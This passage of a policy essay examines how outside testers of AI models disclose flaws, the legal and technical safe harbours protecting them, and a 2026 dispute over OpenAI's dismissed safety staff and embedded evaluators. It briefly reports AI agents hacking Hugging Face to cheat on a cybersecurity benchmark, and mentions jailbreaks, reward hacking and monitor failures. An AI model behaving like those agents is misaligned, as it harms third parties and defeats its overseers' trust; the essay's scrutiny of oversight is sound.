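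If the managers don't answer, or if they are the problem, the tester can go to the board or a regulator. Either can hear confidential evidence without making it public, and may have the power to act on it. But when Labenz approached a director, the director asked the managers whether to believe him, and Labenz had no chance to reply. Going to an overseer can replace going public only if the overseer examines the evidence for itself and hears both sides. A regulator is more independent than a board, but it may have little authority over a developer's safety programme. Rules on reporting incidents, such as those in the EU AI Act, may not help, since a tester who thinks a company's plans are weak may have no incident to report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to let testers notify governments about jailbreaks, and the case for letting testers notify them about weaknesses in a safety programme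 is at least as strong. Whether the law protects a tester who does so is a separate question.

The argument for going public is similar to Schneier's. People outside the company bear much of the risk, and managers and directors may not act until others are watching. Publication also lets other experts find mistakes in the criticism. If the evidence is already public, as it was when SaferAI rated companies' safety frameworks, the tester owes the developer at most a chance to check the facts. If the evidence is confidential, readers have to trust the tester, and the developer may give the next tester less access. Losing access would be serious if the developer acts on private criticism, but would matter much less if the developer ignores it.

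OpenAI's conditions for publishing flaws in other companies' software are a useful test here, although OpenAI didn't write them for this purpose. OpenAI may publish, for example, when the company is unlikely to act, when it has had notice and hasn't acted diligently, or when disclosure is essential to protect the public interest. Labenz was right to wait at first, because a director had promised to look into his concerns, but a year was too long to wait to hear from her. He had a stronger case for speaking earlier about the phishing prompt, which he reported again after each update. By the summer of 2023 he could have told the public that GPT-4 would still help with targeted fraud, without revealing the prompt.

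## What protects a tester from retaliation?

A tester can follow every rule of coordinated disclosure and still face retaliation for publishing. The developer can sue the tester, suspend their account or remove them from a programme. The tester may also lose future work, because the developer can decline to hire them and other developers may hear about the criticism.

No single protection covers all these harms, because they come about in different ways. Somebody at the company has to decide to sue, but a suspension may begin with an automatic filter that can't distinguish a tester from a criminal. A developer may be able to remove a tester just by leaving their name off the next list of invitations. Since 2024, most proposals to protect testers have dealt with lawsuits and suspensions.

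### Where the idea of an AI safe harbour came from

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a March 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues, borrowed its main idea from computer security, where many companies promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith. The paper covers only models that developers have already released.

Drawing on their own and other researchers' experiences, Longpre and colleagues reported that many researchers waited for somebody else to go first and then copied whatever that person had got away with. Some had reason to choose milder problems, such as harmful text instead of disturbing images. It was unclear whether researchers could publish the prompts that broke a model, and a cautious researcher might show them only to close contacts, which would make the work harder for others to repeat. In a talk about the proposal, *A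 Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, the speaker added that researchers feared losing the chance of a job at the companies they tested.

The group knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The group withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't judge whether the companies had good cause. It also admitted that the sample may understate the problem, because it left out anyone the terms of service had scared off.

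Fear of suspension also affected which models people tested. Meta's Llama models were popular partly because researchers could run them on their own computers, without an account that a company could close. But a researcher who tests only Llama learns little about the closed products that millions of people use.

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for how they enforced their rules. They found evidence of an appeals process at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney, but Midjourney also suspended the most researchers, so having an appeals process evidently isn't much of a guide to how a company behaves. Several companies already had safe harbours, but mainly for traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. Anthropic and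 Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after reading an early draft of the paper.

### The legal safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues proposed that each developer make two voluntary commitments. The first is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue, or threaten to sue, anyone who does good-faith research under the developer's disclosure policy. The developer would treat the research as authorised under computer-crime law, not claim that the tester had illegally bypassed copyright protections, and waive any terms that forbade the work. If somebody else sued the tester, the developer would state publicly that the research was in good faith.

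In return, testers would stay within the permitted systems, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would avoid harming users and delete any personal data they came across. The paper's most important condition is that the developer must not be the only judge of good faith. Otherwise, a developer could promise to protect testers who act in good faith and then decide that a tester who had embarrassed it hadn't done so.

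A company can give up its own right to sue a tester, but it can't guarantee that a prosecutor won't bring charges. In some places it is a crime to make certain images with an AI model, whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues therefore wanted governments to issue guidance on testing for illegal content and, where appropriate, to protect such testing by law.

### The technical safe harbour

A tester who is safe from a lawsuit can still lose their account, so the second commitment is a technical safe harbour. The developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and would not restrict research because it went against the company's interests. It would also offer an appeal and reinstate researchers it had wrongly suspended.

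The paper suggested two ways to run this. In the first, universities or other trusted organisations would approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would give them access through its own keys to the developer's system, so the developer could trace any misuse to the organisation responsible. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. The paper acknowledged that a developer might accept only a few partners or leave out the more critical ones.

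The alternative is to review suspensions afterwards. The developer would publish its criteria, answer appeals within a set time and give reasons, ideally using independent reviewers. This would help uninvited researchers without university support, but they would have no access while they waited.

### Would criminals claim to be researchers?

One objection to a safe harbour is that anyone caught asking a model for a weapon recipe could claim to be testing it. Longpre and colleagues answered that protection should depend on what people do rather than who they are. Testers would have to justify their conduct afterwards, and someone who had used the recipe or never reported the flaw would not be protected. The developer could still act against misuse.

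This answer works well for lawsuits, because a court looks at the evidence after the event, but less well for suspensions. A developer may have to decide within minutes whether to block an account, long before an honest tester would have filed a report. A criminal could also report one jailbreak and keep a better one. For the most dangerous subjects, approval in advance seems much safer than an appeal, even though it brings back the problem of who chooses the testers.

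### What companies have adopted since

Developers were slow at first to protect outside testers. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer of foundation models (large models that other products build on) offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. That same month, IBM (2025) published a safe harbour, but defined the protected work as research into security flaws. Work showing that a chatbot encouraged self-harm would not easily fit that definition.

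HackerOne, which runs bug bounties and disclosure programmes for other organisations, announced a safe harbour for AI research in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). It covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures and tests for unintended outputs. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, an organisation that adopts it should not decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith. If the organisation and the tester can't agree, they should look to accepted practice in the field. The organisation also can't withdraw the protection retroactively over a later disagreement.

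HackerOne's terms therefore meet the 2024 paper's most important condition, but each organisation chooses whether to adopt them. New programmes include HackerOne's older safe harbour for ordinary security research by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Adopting the AI version doesn't change which systems testers may examine, so a company could adopt it and still leave its main model out of the programme.

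The HackerOne statement is also mostly a legal safe harbour. It authorises the research and commits the organisation not to take legal action, but it doesn't commit the organisation to keep testers' accounts open or invite them back.

### Computer-crime and copyright law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law from 1986, lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who bypass technical protections on copyrighted works. Both laws also carry criminal penalties in some cases.

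It isn't clear how either law applies to a jailbreak. The tester usually has a valid account and uses the same interface as everyone else. A developer could argue that its terms of service authorise only certain uses, but writing a clever prompt is quite different from breaking into a server. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that the legal analysis was complicated. The uncertainty is itself a problem, because a graduate student can't easily afford to settle the question in court.

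In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the company's AI safe harbour was meant to build on efforts like this one. The policy is useful, but it doesn't stop a company from suing, and it defines research in terms of security flaws. Researchers petitioned for an exemption from section 1201 to investigate bias in generative AI, but the US Copyright Office declined to recommend it in October 2024.

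### California's SB 53

Whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing, usually from retaliation by their own employer. Many cover only reports of lawbreaking. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites an open letter from June 2024 in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this limit, because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. The same limit affects testers who criticise a developer's safety programme, because a developer can have a poor plan for its next model without breaking any law.

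SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, partly solves this problem for employees of the companies that train the most powerful models. Any employee can report a violation of the law, including a false statement by a large developer about how it manages catastrophic risk. A smaller group, "covered employees", can also report a "specific and substantial danger" from such a risk even when nobody has broken a law. The statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

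The law covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also come from certain causes, such as expert-level help with biological weapons or a model that evades its developer's control. In the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for the final debate, business groups including TechNet argued that these terms were too subjective and that researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk. This is a fair worry, but a law that covered only the risks everyone agreed on would not protect people who gave early warnings.

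SB 53 gives outside testers almost no protection from retaliation. The legislature removed contractors from its whistleblower protections in the September 2025 amendments, which also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that evaluation providers aren't protected either, even if they help with a government investigation. A contractor who works full-time for one developer over a long period might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but a volunteer like Nathan Labenz would have little chance of doing so.

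Employees who suffer retaliation can sue for damages and ask a court to order the company to stop. The employer's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) noted that they must send a quarterly summary of the reports to all officers and directors except those implicated. Labenz needed a channel like this in 2022, but he could not use one even now because he was not a covered employee.

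The law also protects reports to particular people or agencies, such as the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can investigate. An employee who publishes a critical blog post can't count on that protection.

### The federal bills

The United States has no federal AI whistleblower law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but the bill was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

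The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report public dangers or violations of federal law involving AI. It would stop a company from using an NDA against them for making a protected report. An individual red-teamer whom a developer pays by the hour might well count as an independent contractor, depending on the arrangement. An employee of METR or Apollo Research would not, because the developer has no contract with that person.

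Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, identified this gap and proposed covering anyone who had access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They would also extend the ban on retaliation to any organisation that could influence the person's work through a contract, so that a developer could be liable to an evaluator's staff. There are precedents for this. Congress has protected the employees of federal contractors since 2013, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court held that the whistleblower rules for public companies also protected their contractors' employees.

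The group supports the bill but wants it to protect public disclosure too, when private reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. Without that change, even a tester covered by the bill would be safer writing to a senator than to a newspaper.

Another federal proposal could affect California's law. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), a discussion draft, included a section against retaliation. Its sponsors later split the draft into separate bills, and the one on frontier safety, the FRONTIER Act, went to a House committee in July. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act would bring state laws on frontier safety, including California's, under federal control. Testers could gain or lose protection, depending on which whistleblower terms survived.

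Staff at some evaluators are already protected from retaliation by their own employers. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) describes two federal laws that bar contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients from punishing employees for reporting serious dangers or wrongdoing. An evaluator with a federal grant could therefore break the law by sacking a researcher to please a developer. But the developer could still end its work with the evaluator.

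### The EU code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, offers outside evaluators more than American law does. Developers that sign it agree to give evaluators "appropriate" access to their models, along with information and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code doesn't specify what appropriate access means in practice, and suggests three levels, from querying a model with little background information to examining and retraining it with comprehensive information.

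The code also bars signatories from retaliating legally or technically against independent evaluators for running tests or publishing the findings. In return, evaluators must respect users' data, avoid endangering the public and follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This nearly combines the two safe harbours proposed in 2024. But the promise is in the rules on monitoring models already on the market, so it may not protect someone who tests a model before release.

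The code is voluntary. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU AI Act, while others must show this another way. Breaking the code is therefore not automatically illegal, but a developer that does so could find it harder to satisfy the European Commission, which enforces these duties. An evaluator could complain to the Commission, but has no obvious right to sue under the code.

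| Harm to the tester | Possible protection | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | A legal safe harbour, such as HackerOne's; the EU code | Both are voluntary, and testers must follow the rules on scope and disclosure |
| Criminal charges | The US Justice Department's 2022 policy | It covers security research and is a policy, not a statute |
| Suspended account | A technical safe harbour; the EU code | HackerOne's statement doesn't promise continued access; the code covers only independent evaluators of signatories' models |
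| Removal from a programme | Possibly the EU code; the federal bill, for employees and contractors | The code may not apply before release, and Congress hasn't passed the bill |
| Loss of future work | The federal bill would ban blacklisting of employees and contractors | It would not cover outside evaluators' staff |

### Can a developer simply stop inviting a critic?

In most cases, a developer can stop giving a critical tester access to unreleased models. Among the voluntary proposals, the technical safe harbour would come closest to preventing this, since it includes reinstatement. But it covers accounts for released models, so a tester could keep an ordinary account and never see another unreleased model. California's new audit laws don't help either. They regulate who may audit AI systems but don't require any developer to have an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation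 Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains.

The federal bill is a partial exception, because it provides for reinstatement. If it became law, a paid red-teamer who counted as a contractor might get their place back after a protected report. The amendment by Gitau and colleagues could extend reinstatement to evaluators' staff. In Europe, an evaluator could argue that losing access after a critical report was technical retaliation. But a developer with a duty to use independent evaluators could still meet it by replacing that evaluator with a less critical one.

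A tester would struggle to prove retaliation under any of these rules. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. An employee in that position can at least challenge the dismissal, but a red-teamer's project ends anyway, and the developer need not explain why it chose someone else for the next one. Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation if an employer acts against someone within 90 days of a protected report, but a developer that releases models every few months could easily wait that long.

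A developer can also make access worse without ending it. Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model, information about it and the time allowed for testing, and a developer could cut any of these. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, though nothing suggests that this was a punishment.

A developer can reply that nobody has a right to test its unreleased systems. Besides the risks of misuse and leaked secrets, it can point out that supervising evaluators takes staff time and can interfere with a release. According to Princeton CITP, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI, speaking at the same 2024 workshop as Nicholas Carlini, said there was no clear framework for deciding which outside evaluators were trustworthy, or in what areas. If the law forced developers to keep every evaluator they admitted, they would probably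 admit fewer.

That reply justifies letting a developer choose its testers, but not dropping one for an honest report. Employment law already makes this distinction. A company doesn't have to hire any particular engineer, but under SB 53 it may not punish one for a protected warning. A similar rule for testers would let a developer end an arrangement over a leak, poor work or a lack of staff to supervise the testing. The developer would have to give its reason in writing, and the tester would need someone independent to check it.

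## What happened between OpenAI and its outside evaluators in late 2026?

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside evaluators investigating a serious hacking incident. He says OpenAI told him the reason only verbally and gave no details. Less than three weeks before the dismissals, Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four groups of evaluators, on narrower terms than Altman had suggested.

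### The Hugging Face investigation

In July, some of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) hacked into Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research examine its internal records. Mother Jones reported that they had only two days on site at first, and six in total after later visits.

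The investigators had far more material than they could read in that time, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote in August that the agents' output was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The investigators' report still showed the public how large the attack was and how badly OpenAI's agents had behaved, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR story from October. The investigators called their work "brief", and many people in AI safety wanted evaluators to have more access in future.

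Evaluators on a short visit depend heavily on someone in Korbak's position. They don't know which records exist, what the internal names mean or which engineer built the part that failed, and a helpful contact can tell them. A frightened contact might supply every document they request and never mention the one they didn't know to ask for. A developer can therefore weaken an outside investigation by dismissing employees, even if it doesn't change the contract or remove any of the evaluators.

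### The September promises

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models. He also pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Altman said that day that OpenAI would do the same. His phrase "employee-like access" has no fixed meaning, but most people would expect it to include talking to colleagues and reading what they write to one another.

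Nine days later, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, proposed a more precise standard in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. It recommended that developers start hosting embedded assessments immediately. It wanted them to cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls and permissions that limit those agents, and the models' alignment. The assessments would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating serious problems.

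The White House accord requires much less. Executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the one-page document on 29 September. Each company agrees to have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both. The assessment clause, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), requires the outsider to check independently that the company's safety controls, and its systems for monitoring models and detecting problems, work as they should.

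The clause doesn't specify how much the outsider may see, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the result. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also names no common auditor or single testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. A company could probably satisfy the clause by hiring one sympathetic firm that reported privately to its board. The board committee is more valuable, because it gives an evaluator a body to report to if managers ignore a finding.

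### Three dismissals

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had parted ways with three researchers. The newspaper's sources, quoted by Mowshowitz, said the company believed the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not name the researchers at first.

They were Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led the writing of an influential paper on monitoring models' chains of thought, and both had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for this.

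All three had recently expressed alarm in public. Balesni put the chance that AI would kill everyone at more than 10%. Wang warned that speeding towards AI that improves itself was dangerous. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very glad that the company allowed him to say so.

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI says it dismissed the three for mishandling information. In a public statement on 9 October, it said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). In its first statement, OpenAI had also said they broke "the trust essential to our work".

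OpenAI told NPR that each of the three dismissed employees had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had found a pattern of misconduct, and that it did not link the dismissals to the Hugging Face incident or to communication with METR. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also referred to another breach of trust that the employees' own statements had not mentioned.

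OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for speaking out. It gave journalists an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The memo said the company strongly agreed with what the three had recommended in a letter to its leadership. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that, on the same day as its public statement, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

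### The employees' account

Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. As he understood it, OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, though he wrote that talking to METR was his job. Nobody told him which messages were the problem or when he had sent them, and he received nothing in writing.

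Balesni described a similar conversation, in which OpenAI said it had lost trust in him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to suggest that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. He called the official reason a pretext and invited OpenAI to write to the three of them directly if it had specific concerns.

Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to the inbox for recruitment, and that when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access but it never did. She thought the reasons OpenAI had given the three of them did not make sense, and said people inside the company were spreading vague rumours to discredit them.

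On 8 October they published their four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied leaking concerns about monitoring Astra, OpenAI's latest model, to *The Information*, a news site that had reported on the subject on 1 September. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to support open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere. They also feared that the company might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors "much more limited access and scope".

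The letter warned that the dismissals were making current employees afraid to speak. Balesni later wrote that former colleagues worried OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to him or to outside groups. Such worries would discourage people from helping an evaluator whether or not OpenAI planned any searches.

### What outsiders can and can't judge

The public has seen OpenAI's statements, part of its memo, the letter and the employees' posts, but not the investigation's findings, the policies in question, the messages to METR or any record of who opened the executive's email. METR, which might know what Korbak told it, declined to comment to NPR.

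On this evidence an outsider can't say who is right. Korbak's account and OpenAI's also conflict less than they seem to. An employee whose job is to talk to METR could, in the course of that work, send it something that company policy doesn't allow. A manager could consider this a serious breach even if the employee considered it ordinary cooperation. OpenAI called its policies clear. The three asked it to explain how employees may work with outside safety groups, so that nobody would have to guess "where the shifting lines now are". If OpenAI published its rules, readers could at least see whether an employee acting in good faith would have found them hard to follow.

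Wang's explanation that a request to the IT department went unanswered would account for why she could still open the inbox. It does not establish whether she opened it after the recruitment work ended, though OpenAI's records probably could.

The timing looks suspicious because OpenAI dismissed three prominent safety advocates together, during a public argument about safety. Mowshowitz noted that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the employees, largely because of OpenAI's record. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, says OpenAI used a pretext to dismiss him after he took security concerns to the board. But those outsiders had no special access to the evidence. Korbak says OpenAI had let him criticise it openly, which is slight evidence against the idea that the company dismissed people simply for disagreeing with it.

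OpenAI may have good reasons for saying so little. An employer can face legal trouble if it publishes accusations against former staff, and Mowshowitz accepted that there might be ethical and practical obstacles too. OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in controlling what employees tell evaluators, because redacting a report achieves little if employees have already shared the same secrets in private messages. But if Korbak's account of the meeting is right, these reasons don't explain why OpenAI would refuse to give him the particulars in writing. He already knew what he had told METR, so a private letter would have revealed very little.

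Whichever account is true, a cautious employee would probably say less to the next evaluator. Other employees know that OpenAI's contact for METR lost his job and blames his conversations with METR, and they can't check whether he did something they would never do. OpenAI could reduce their fear by publishing clear rules for these conversations, even if it never discussed the three cases again.

OpenAI and METR continued to work together. On 22 October METR and Redwood published the summary of a separate exercise they had carried out that summer on OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI said the findings had helped it strengthen its safeguards, and told the evaluators it had patched every vulnerability that affected the safeguards in use. METR and Redwood had not verified the patches, according to a Reuters report published by Channel NewsAsia.

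### What Anthropic did about its pledge

Anthropic moved faster than OpenAI. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, it named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work, which includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic said each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic planned to add other evaluators, and Accenture can work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*.

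The choice of Accenture raised questions about independence. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the conditions were that AI developers should not own or govern the evaluator, that the two should have no other significant business together, and that no payment should depend on the findings. Accenture fails the second condition because it and Anthropic had announced a joint business group in December 2025. It may still do competent technical work, but a reassuring report from Accenture alone would not persuade many sceptics.

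In October, Anthropic gave METR access similar to an employee's. METR is a better answer to that objection because it uses its own funding. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence too, pointing to its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Personal ties can influence an evaluator without any payment, but METR's October review sharply criticised Anthropic's risk report, which would be surprising if it wanted to protect the company.

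METR's November study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating is indirect evidence of the company's attitude. The study began before the embedded work, so it can't show that Anthropic has kept its pledge. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed data on released and unreleased models, staffing and computing power, read employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's access had limits, but Anthropic had invited it to examine a claim in the company's risk report and shared much more than METR had expected, as Rodriguez said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

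METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss after Anthropic's redactions, so readers know roughly what is missing. Anthropic gave METR generous access but strictly limited what it could show to others. The pledge concerned access, and Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in providing it.

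### The programme OpenAI announced in November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. California sued OpenAI the same week. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

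OpenAI said it would base each assessor's access on what the evaluation needed. That access could include source code, training data, monitoring systems, versions of a model saved during training, and discussions with the engineers responsible. The table below lists what OpenAI and the assessors have announced.

| Assessor | Subject | Time and staff | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning; later, another test of its monitoring | No published figures | The first phase covers only one training run |
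| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Assessors may discuss confidential matters only with approved staff |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) | Six weeks | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
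| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | No published figures | It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI had not used the dismissals to drop METR, though the three had feared it would. METR's first task also looks substantial, and is a much larger job than six days with the records of one incident. METR will be able to read records of what a model did during reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding it for good results. It will also be able to test versions from different stages of the training and look for failures that OpenAI's own monitors missed. Within the agreed limits, it will set its own priorities.

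But the letter had also warned of limited access and scope, and the evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. There was only a preliminary agreement for the second METR assessment. No public evidence connects the narrower scope to the dispute over Korbak, and a developer might scale back an ambitious proposal for ordinary reasons of time and security.

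Goodfire is the least convincing choice as an independent assessor. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to debug and improve models, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Better tools for seeing inside a model don't give outsiders a check on OpenAI, though they may do more for safety than another public report.

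### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

The November programme plausibly meets the White House accord, which OpenAI cited in its announcement. But it doesn't meet the September promise in any ordinary sense of "employee-like", because Apollo's staff can talk freely only with approved employees and no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack. According to Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. OpenAI's description of the programme, however, includes discussions with staff.

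The lack of Slack access matters because evaluators often learn most from what people wrote before they knew anyone would check. If an engineer told a colleague on Slack that a monitor kept failing, an assessor who saw only approved documents might never find out. Slack also contains gossip, personal matters and unrelated secrets, so OpenAI has reason not to share all of it, but it could have shared the channels where the relevant teams discuss their work.

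Critics of the programme sometimes ask for more access than most employees have. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that the company gave each assessor different terms, but different tasks need different access, and few employees can open every system. METR suggested a more reasonable standard in October, that evaluators should ideally have code and infrastructure access comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. By that standard, METR's access to the training run may turn out to be quite good. But the restrictions on Apollo's conversations remain hard to defend, because an employee studying deception in models would not need permission to ask a colleague about it.

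Of the areas GovAI recommended assessing, the programme covers monitoring and alignment, but none of the four has the security controls and permissions of internal agents as its announced subject. This gap is surprising, because agents had already broken into another company. Six weeks and four months are also much too short to count as continuous assessment, though Apollo's two reports would come close to GovAI's quarterly rate while the pilot lasts.

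OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet. It said it expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI is right about the lack of standards, and Anthropic had said the same in September. Starting with a pilot is also sensible when a mistake could expose unreleased models. But the lack of an industry-wide standard doesn't explain why OpenAI fell short of the one Altman had set.

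Korbak called the September promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have the same access as employees, and fails if the company hires them for a specific job. A specific job can still produce a good report, as the summer exercise on monitoring did, but the company may define the job so narrowly that the auditors never reach the problem. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme as better than nothing and hoped it would lead to full access.

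## Does dependence on access make testers quieter?

Wider access would help evaluators find more faults, but it would also give them more to lose by publishing what they find. Testers who hope to examine a developer's next model may suspect that a harsh report would make an invitation less likely. That suspicion gives them a reason to soften or omit criticism, even if nobody at the company has threatened them.

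### An invented example

Suppose a tester values continued access at 100 and publishing a critical report at 15. If the tester thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer will respond by ending the access, the expected loss from publishing is 20. That is more than the report is worth to the tester, who therefore stays silent. The tester would publish only if the chance of losing access were below 15%.

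Testers have to decide whether to criticise a developer publicly before they see how it reacts, so their decision depends on how they expect it to react. Even a tolerant developer may have quiet testers if they have heard that another tester was removed and don't know why.

Testers can also publish a milder report. They might describe the company's monitoring as "still developing" when they think it is inadequate, or put the worst finding in an appendix. In the table below, we assume such a report is worth 9 to the tester and carries a 5% chance of removal.

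| Choice | Value of publishing | Chance of removal | Expected cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Full criticism of a strict developer | 15 | 20% | 20 | −5 |
| Milder criticism of a strict developer | 9 | 5% | 5 | 4 |
| Full criticism of a tolerant developer | 15 | 10% | 10 | 5 |

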